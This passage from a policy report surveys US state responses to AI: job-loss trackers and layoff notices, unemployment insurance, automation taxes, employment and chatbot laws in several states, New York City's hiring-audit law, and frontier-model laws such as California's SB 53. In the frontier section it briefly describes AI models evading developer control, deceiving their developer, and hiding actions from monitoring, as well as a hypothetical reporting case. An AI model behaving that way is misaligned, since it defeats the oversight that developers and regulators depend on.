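Later data have not changed the overall result. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues report in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) that high-exposure claims rose modestly in September 2026 after seasonal adjustment but stayed within their recent range.

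The tracker's main weakness is that it covers only people who claim unemployment benefits. Many laid-off workers find another job without claiming. Graduates looking for a first job usually cannot claim because eligibility depends on past earnings, so the tracker largely misses the young people who appear to have fared worst.

Governor Newsom had called for a dashboard of this kind in an executive order in May 2026. The order also gave state agencies 180 days, until mid-November, to recommend changes to the layoff-notice act to make it a better source of early warnings. It directed them to add questions about technology and staffing to the state's monthly jobs report, and to examine severance standards, employee ownership and "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in income-producing assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-Related Legislation Aims to Prepare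 California Businesses for Potential Disruption*. Most of the order calls for studies and recommendations, and Reuters (2026) notes that it leaves possible changes to the layoff-notice act for later. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the results.

### Unemployment insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance has an advantage over notices, reports and trackers because nobody has to determine whether AI caused a job loss. A worker replaced by software gets the same benefit as one whose employer went bankrupt.

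In California, unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's previous weekly earnings, up to $450 a week, for at most 26 weeks. This cap matters more for job losses caused by AI than for those from many earlier causes, because the occupations exposed to AI include well-paid ones. Anyone who earned more than $900 a week receives less than half of their previous earnings. A software developer who earned $2,500 a week receives 18 percent of that, and at most $11,700 over 26 weeks.

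A state could raise the cap on unemployment benefits or pay them for longer without needing employers to disclose anything. But it would have to pay for the increase, usually through payroll taxes on employers, and the extra money would go only to people who had lost a job. Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of a worker's wage and does not help much if the occupation is shrinking.

Retraining is meant for that case, and it can also reach people who haven't been laid off. Kertai prefers it to mandatory reporting. California has 45 local workforce boards that provide training and job-search help. In 2026 the state gave nearly $750,000 to develop an AI strategy for them, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). That is under $17,000 per board, and it pays for planning rather than courses.

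Knowing what to teach is difficult. A customer service agent who retrains as a bookkeeper may have moved from one occupation exposed to AI to another. The tracker can help by showing where claims are rising, and the notices under SB 951 will list the tasks that employers are automating. But neither shows which jobs will still exist when a two-year course ends.

### Taxes on automation

New York also considered taxing companies that replaced workers with AI. Hinchey's first version of the Labor Information Act, in 2025, included such a tax and would have used the revenue to help cover the resulting gap. Hinchey told National Law Review that people kept asking where the money would go, and that the sponsors removed the tax because they could not answer clearly enough. Oliver Roberts, who runs an AI programme at Washington University's law school and worked on the revision, gave a different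 reason for dropping it: the state should not penalise companies for adopting technology that makes them more productive.

A tax would also make it harder to tell which job losses AI caused. Employers lose nothing by overstating AI's role in a report, but few would attribute any job losses to AI if they had to pay tax on each one.

The design of the tax could also change how employers cut jobs. If a state charged companies $10,000 for each worker they laid off because of AI, a company that dismissed 60 people would owe $600,000, but it would owe nothing if it waited for 60 people to leave and did not replace them. The tax would protect existing staff, at least for a time, while giving employers another reason not to hire young people. Taxing the software would avoid this incentive, but that tax would fall equally on businesses that use AI to expand and hire.

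States already tax layoffs mildly, whatever the cause. They generally charge employers a higher unemployment-insurance rate if more of their former workers have claimed benefits.

### Rules that keep a person in the job

The most direct way for a state to protect jobs is to forbid employers to automate them. New York has done this for its public sector. Its LOADinG Act of 2024 began as a bill on transparency in government AI. After three rounds of amendments, it is mainly a job-protection law, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. It covers nearly every public employer in the state, including school districts, towns and public universities. These employers may not use an automated system to displace employees, cut their pay or take over duties they currently perform. The latest provisions took effect in 2026 and expire on 1 July 2028, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

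The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the ban on transferring duties applies even when nobody would lose a job or any pay, so it may stop an agency from using software to clear a backlog of claims. The Public Employees Federation, a union, supported extending the protections. Its president, Wayne Spence, told Walker that if the state was going to embrace AI, it had to make sure the union's members had protection. The Act protects current posts more firmly than any notice could, but it leaves residents with higher costs or slower services. Unlike a private company, a school district cannot respond by moving to another state.

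States have so far required private employers to leave certain decisions to people, but not to keep a set number of jobs. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws that prohibit lawyers from fully handing over to AI core work such as drafting briefs, and that protect clinicians' right to use their own judgement, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Another new law requires a person to review certain dismissals. These laws keep a person responsible, but one lawyer could still supervise software that does the work of five.

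### An invented example: 200 posts

An insurance company runs a customer service office with 400 employees and introduces an AI system that handles most calls. Within a year, the company no longer needs 200 of its existing and planned jobs. It lays off 60 people in a single month, does not replace another 100 who leave voluntarily, and cancels 40 new jobs intended for recent graduates. Of the 60 people laid off, 45 claim unemployment benefits.

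The table shows what each instrument would record if the company answered honestly. The California and New York rows each assume that the office is in that state.

| Instrument | 60 layoffs | 100 posts not refilled | 40 planned posts cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951, as signed | All 60, with AI as the cause | None | None |
| SB 951, early version | All 60, with AI as the cause | Those in any job for which hiring had permanently stopped | Possibly, on the same condition |
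| California's tracker | The 45 who claim, without a cause | None | None |
| New York's layoff-notice form | None | None | None |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act, if signed | All 60, as an estimate | All 100, as an estimate | None |

New York's form would not record this layoff because the office is too large. The state requires notice of a mass layoff if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up at least a third of the workplace. Sixty people are 15 percent of this office, so the company would not have to file. It would have to file for the same layoff at an office of 180. New York's law can therefore be much weaker than California's for a large workplace, even though its minimum of 25 employees is lower.

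California's signed law covers 30 percent of the lost posts, and the Labor Information Act would cover 80 percent. The cancelled graduate jobs are the hardest to record. No one ever held them, so they are not "previously filled positions", and the company may have planned them only in a spreadsheet. If the company had laid off 49 people and let 11 more posts lapse, none of the 200 lost posts would have appeared in California's notices.

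Unemployment insurance would pay the 45 people who filed claims. Retraining could in principle reach everyone, including the graduates, but the local workforce board would learn about the office only from the layoff notice.

### What limits the states

Two federal statutes limit how states can regulate private employers. One is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs union organising and collective bargaining. The Supreme Court has long read it to bar states from regulating conduct that the Act protects or prohibits, and from interfering with bargaining tactics that Congress meant to leave unregulated. A state that required private companies to bargain with a union before installing AI would probably lose in court. The Act does not cover state and local governments as employers, which is one reason New York could go much further with the LOADinG Act.

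The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Besides pensions, these plans can include health cover, unemployment benefits and training programmes that employers provide. A state would therefore run a serious legal risk if it required employers to set up a continuing fund to retrain the workers they replaced. It could more safely fund retraining through a tax and run the programme itself.

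Federal law allows states to require some forms of severance pay. In *Fort Halifax Packing Co. v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a Maine law that required companies closing a large plant to pay each worker a week's wages per year of service. A single payment needed no ongoing administration, so it did not create a benefit plan under ERISA. The National Labor Relations Act did not preempt the law either, because states may set minimum standards for both union and non-union workers. A one-off severance payment for workers whom AI replaces, one of the ideas that agencies are to study under Newsom's order, could follow the same model. New Jersey already requires severance pay in many mass layoffs, whatever the cause.

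A state's budget also limits what it can do. Almost every state has to balance its operating budget, so it cannot borrow to cover a long slump as the federal government can. Widespread layoffs would cut income-tax revenue just as more people needed benefits and training. States can borrow from the federal government to keep paying unemployment insurance, but if they take too long to repay the loans, federal payroll taxes go up for employers in the state.

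Employers can also leave the state, and customer service is easier to move than a factory. The insurer in the example could move its remaining 240 employees to Nevada and keep serving Californians. California's act requires 60 days' notice when an employer moves an operation 100 miles or more, but does not stop the move. States therefore have reason to be more cautious about taxes and bans than about notices, which cost employers little. The risk of relocation also limits how much severance any one state can require.

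### Would national policy make state action unnecessary?

One could conclude from these limits that the federal government should handle job loss. If AI raised unemployment nationwide, the most powerful responses would be national: lower interest rates, federal spending, and emergency extensions of unemployment benefits. Senator Josh Hawley has cited projections of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years. No state could finance an adequate response to unemployment that high on its own.

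National economic policy works on total demand and total income, and leaves a good deal undone even when it succeeds. An interest-rate cut may help create jobs somewhere, but the insurer's staff still need to be told that their office will shrink in 60 days, and need help finding out which local employers are hiring and which courses they could start. Local workforce boards do that work. They also have to act when a local closure is too small to affect the national unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and so does not prompt a national response.

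The argument for state action is weaker for collecting data. A company can cut jobs in one state while adding them in another, so a state report may count a transfer as a loss. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, according to Giella. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. A common federal form would make figures from different states comparable, though employers would still decide whether AI was the cause.

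## What can a state do for consumers, job applicants and children harmed by AI?

States can address many of the harms AI does to consumers, job applicants and children by enforcing existing laws on deception, discrimination and defective products. For example, a landlord who turns tenants away because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a screening program made the choice. States can also place specific duties on businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, and on companies that run chatbots.

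| Route | Who must act | Who enforces | What a victim must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Any business, whatever tools it uses | The attorney general, a civil rights agency, or the victim in court | A deceptive practice and usually a loss; worse results for a protected group; or a defect that caused an injury |
| Duties on deployers | Employers, lenders, landlords and others that use AI to decide about people | Usually a public official; in Illinois, also the victim | That the business skipped a required step, such as a notice |
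| Duties on chatbot providers | The company that runs the chatbot | The attorney general; in California, also an injured user | That the company broke a duty and, for damages, that this caused an injury |

### Enforcing existing law

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. To enforce it, an attorney general generally has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable people, not that any particular person lost money. Attorneys general can also demand a company's internal records before they sue, which customers cannot do.

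That power matters most when victims don't know how they were harmed. In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Campbell alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, disadvantaging Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test the model for such effects. Refused applicants saw only the refusal, so they could hardly have brought the case themselves. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to Campbell's office. The case relied on consumer protection and fair-lending law, not an AI statute.

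Job applicants can win a discrimination case without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, they can show that a hiring practice rejects a protected group at a markedly higher rate, and the employer must then justify the practice as necessary for the job. But it is difficult for applicants to get the figures they need. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle federal claims that its software automatically rejected older applicants. One of them had discovered the rule by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Applying twice in this way exposes a strict age cutoff, but it would not reveal a model that scores older people slightly lower on average.

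*Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of access to evidence in disputes over algorithms, lists iTutorGroup among the cases where claimants had full access and obtained a remedy. In three others, against Uber, Lyft and LinkedIn, claimants had no access and lost. Better evidence might not have changed all three outcomes, because arbitration agreements blocked the claims against Uber and Lyft. In another case, *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are suing the vendor of a screening tool instead of the employers that used it. The case began in 2023 and had not ended when the study appeared. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and since then more of that enforcement has fallen to states and private plaintiffs.

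Product liability law applies when a product physically injures someone. A family that sues a chatbot company must show that a defect or the lack of a needed warning caused the injury. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with that family and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The consumer protection suit that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 is too recent to have resolved such questions either.

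### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado was the first state to place broad duties on businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of each system every year.

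No business ever had to comply with the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite publicly stated reservations, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators passed *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which moved the date to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

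Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court's order. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, calls the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

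| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Looking for bias | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | No duty |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent link or posted notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Required | Required within 30 days |
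| Correcting personal data | Required | Required for factual errors, not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The law firm Ogletree Deakins identifies the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessments as the main things Colorado gave up. Those duties required a company to find out whether its own system discriminated. Under the replacement law, a company can use a biased system without checking it for bias. The company remains liable under the state's anti-discrimination law, but someone else has to discover the bias.

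The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is stricter on liability. It divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did wrong, and it voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor whose tool discriminates when an employer uses it as intended can therefore no longer use its sales contract to shift its liability to the employer.

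The human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. But a business can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable, and the text does not define that phrase.

Suppose an accountant in Denver applies for a job in March 2027 and receives a rejection on 10 March, after software ranked the applicants. The employer has until 9 April to explain the decision and the software's role in it. If asked, the employer must also identify the software, its version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used. If the employer doesn't explain, the accountant cannot sue over that and has to complain to the attorney general. If the attorney general sends the employer a notice of violation on 1 June, the employer has until 31 July to fix the violation. The accountant may then get an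 explanation, but the employer will probably have filled the job.

Whether the attorney general acts will depend partly on staff. The act gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it will need another 0.4 of a full-time post. That adds two working days a week to cover all the employers, lenders, landlords and schools in Colorado that use such systems, although the office can also draw on its existing staff. Businesses get a chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty, unless they break the law knowingly or repeatedly, but this provision expires in 2030.

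The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard reports that the attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026 and that, at an October hearing, businesses asked what counts as meaningful review. A federal court has stayed enforcement while it considers a lawsuit by xAI, so the first notices may come later than the statute provides.

### Employment laws in Connecticut, Illinois and California

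Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026, resembles Colorado's replacement law but applies its rules on automated decisions only to employment. The rest of its 39 sections cover subjects including social media, companion chatbots and whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. From October 2027, before using a decision tool, employers must tell applicants and staff in writing the tool's name and purpose, and which personal data it will analyse and how.

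Only Connecticut's attorney general can enforce these duties. The attorney general must give employers 60 days to fix a violation, but only until the end of 2027. The notices start in October of that year, so the guaranteed grace period covers only their first three months. SB 5 gives employers a reason to look for bias, which Colorado's replacement does not. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by blaming the software, but a court may take into account that the employer tested it for bias.

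The Connecticut law's reach is less clear. It applies to tools that are a "substantial factor" in a decision. Holland & Knight (2026) describes this as any factor that helps make the decision and could alter the outcome, while Sheppard describes it as one that meaningfully alters the outcome. A program that suggests an order for reading applications might meet the first description but not the second.

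Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A worker can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court, so enforcement does not depend on the attorney general's priorities.

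The Illinois law also requires employers to give notice when they use AI, but leaves the details to the department. The department's proposed rules would have covered résumé screening, targeted job adverts, game-like tests and software that analyses facial expressions in video interviews (National Law Review's *Illinois’ Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026)). It published them on 15 May 2026 and withdrew them on 2 June, citing the need to work with other agencies (National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026)). Employers must still give notice, but have no official guidance on what it should say.

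California's SB 947 protects people who already have a job. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. When an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result and may use the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If that person cannot do so, the employer may not use the result. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) traces the bill to Newsom's 2025 veto of SB 7, a broader bill. Newsom objected that SB 7's notice requirements would cover even harmless tools.

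*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the employer to tell the worker, when giving them the decision, that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person reviewed the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

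SB 947 does not define "primarily," so employers can argue that they relied mainly on something else. But once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Because employers hold most of the relevant records, putting the burden of proof on them may matter more to a dismissed worker than the size of the penalty.

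### Duties on chatbot providers

Chatbot laws regulate how the product behaves, because when a chatbot harms a child, there is usually no decision that its provider could explain or reconsider. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable user could be misled, and to maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide. An operator that knows a user is a child must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

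SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families can establish fault more easily under SB 243 than under product liability law, because not having a suicide-prevention procedure violates the statute whether or not a jury would find the chatbot defective. They still have to link the missing procedure to the injury.

One weakness of SB 243 is that the operator writes the procedure and nobody outside the company has to test it. California's September 2026 chatbot law addresses this by requiring risk assessments and independent audits. An audit can find a danger before a child is harmed, but its value depends on what the auditor examines and what happens to companies that ignore the requirement. New York City has the longest record of problems with both audit scope and enforcement.

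### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law does not require the audit to show that the tool is fair, nor does it stop an employer that publishes a bad result from continuing to use the tool.

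Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may have used no such tool, sent their notices by email, or decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city's rules make that last decision easy. An employer must commission an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. A company that gives a software score 30 percent of the weight, an interview 40 percent and references 30 percent ordinarily needs no audit. A competitor that gives the same software's score 50 percent does need one. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell an employer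 that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover. The study calls this "null compliance". Colorado's replacement act would probably cover both companies, because it requires only that a system's output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

Employers also had reason not to publish their audits. A poor result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the damages could exceed the city's fines. At $1,500 a day, those fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Nearly all the audits the students found reported that the tools selected every group at a rate at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have performed that well, or employers with worse results may have kept their audits private.

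Good overall results can also hide bias in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because it appears to let auditors merge data from different positions or even different employers. In this invented example, a tool favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. The impact ratio is the lower of the two groups' success rates divided by the higher.

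| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Nursing | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 130 of 300 (43%) | 130 of 300 (43%) | 1.0 |

Both jobs fall well below the 80 percent mark, but the combined figure shows no disparity. A woman who wanted to be an engineer could not find out about the disparity in engineering from the published audit.

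By early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 published audit reports. A year later the New York State Comptroller examined the city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

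These failures come from enforcement as well as from the law's design, and a city can fix enforcement more easily than it can rewrite the law. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). It also plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and in the autumn of 2026 it warned businesses about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. Employers still decide how much weight a tool carries, and therefore whether the law applies.

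### Who still goes without help

State law works best when the victim knows about the harm, the responsible company does business in the state, and someone can trace what happened. All three conditions hold when a company uses an algorithm to fire a worker, and they may hold when a family has a record of a child's conversations with an AI. When a job applicant is rejected, the company usually does business in the state, but the applicant usually doesn't know about the harm and no one can trace it.

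Supporters of notice laws can reply that notices are meant to reveal hidden harm. An applicant who learns that software ranked the applications can at least ask about it. If 200 rejected applicants told Colorado's attorney general that the same product had been used on their applications, the office would have a reason to demand the records that show whether the product is biased. The replacement act makes this feasible because it lets applicants find out the software's name and version and requires companies to keep records for three years.

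According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits that New York's Local Law 144 requires. Colorado's explanations should work better because companies send them directly to the people they refuse, rather than posting them on a website. But each explanation covers only one person's case, so even if every explanation is accurate, a biased system could stay in use unless the attorney general collects complaints and investigates the patterns in them. The impact assessments that Colorado abandoned would have required companies to examine the risk of discrimination themselves, but would have relied on them to do so honestly.

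Small losses run into Smuha's threshold problem. Someone overcharged $20 by a pricing algorithm is unlikely to hire a lawyer to recover it, even if the algorithm overcharges a million people. A public agency can add such losses together. In September 2026, New York City's consumer agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over underpaid and late wages, including $115 million for more than 260,000 delivery workers, or about $440 each. That case concerned pay rules, not AI, but the same approach would work for small losses caused by an algorithm. The city is also considering a bill that would let nonprofits sue on the public's behalf, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

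Rules on deployers are weakest when the fault lies in the model. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors normally have access to the training data. If 500 employers use the same biased tool, a state can pursue them one at a time, but only the vendor can correct the model. New York City could not impose duties on vendors based elsewhere. A state has somewhat more reach, and Colorado requires developers that do business there to tell their customers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. But a developer that has never tested its system for bias may not know of any to disclose.

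## What can a state do about catastrophic and national-security risks?

The rules that protect job applicants and consumers mostly apply to businesses that use AI, so they do little about catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to release a virus will ignore a notice requirement, and the company that built the AI model they use is best placed to refuse them help. California, New York and Illinois have therefore placed duties on frontier developers. A state can also make an attack harder regardless of which model the attacker uses, for example by controlling who can buy synthetic DNA.

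### From liability to transparency

California first tried to hold developers responsible for the harm their models caused. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier rules, notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that supply computing power, and that its shutdown requirement was among its most controversial parts.

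When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. A month later Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, around those recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

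Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 they added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it from the final text, CSIS reports. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Amendments also weakened New York's RAISE Act by removing its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death.

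SB 1047 would have allowed a judge to find a developer's precautions inadequate, whatever the developer had promised. Under SB 53, a judge can mostly decide only whether the developer published what it had to, told the truth and kept its own commitments.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is classed as large, and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company need not be based in California. In *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, Crowell & Moring expects the state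 to enforce the law against anyone who sells AI products there.

Computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model could become dangerous while staying below the threshold. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

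**Catastrophic risk** has a long definition in SB 53. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
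- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is providing human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the second category however much damage it does. Ten separate poisonings that kill ten people each would not qualify either, because each is its own incident and none is large enough. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, drops in share prices, and information that is publicly available in similar form from sources other than AI models.

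A large developer must publish a safety plan, known as a frontier AI framework, that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model crosses them, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

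Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Companies may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries on internal use of their models, normally every three months. These cover dangers that arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model to write code or run experiments.

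The law requires developers to report four kinds of **critical safety incident**: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

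**Whistleblowers** have the strongest protection if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this but don't have to show that the company broke a law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

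An engineer on another team who finds the same danger has less protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but many dangerous decisions would not break any law.

Penalties are low for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can seek them, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the penalty section covers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

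### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template. The table compares California's SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins give the same penalties, starting date and audit date for the signed version as the engrossed bill does.

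| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
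| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years; developers share the office's costs | Every year; developers share the agency's costs |
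| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First state report on incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 | Due by 1 January 2029 |

State deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident differ in both length and starting point. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 1 March 2028 a developer has good reason to believe that one of its models has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring system, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Saturday. It has until 16 March to report to California, and perhaps longer, because California's deadline runs from when the developer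 "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that the law does not define that word. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation.

New York also has more control over how its law develops, because its new office can write rules and add reporting or publication requirements without returning to the legislature. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and a contact person to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement works as a register rather than a safety licence, since the office does not judge the model before accepting the statement. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owes.

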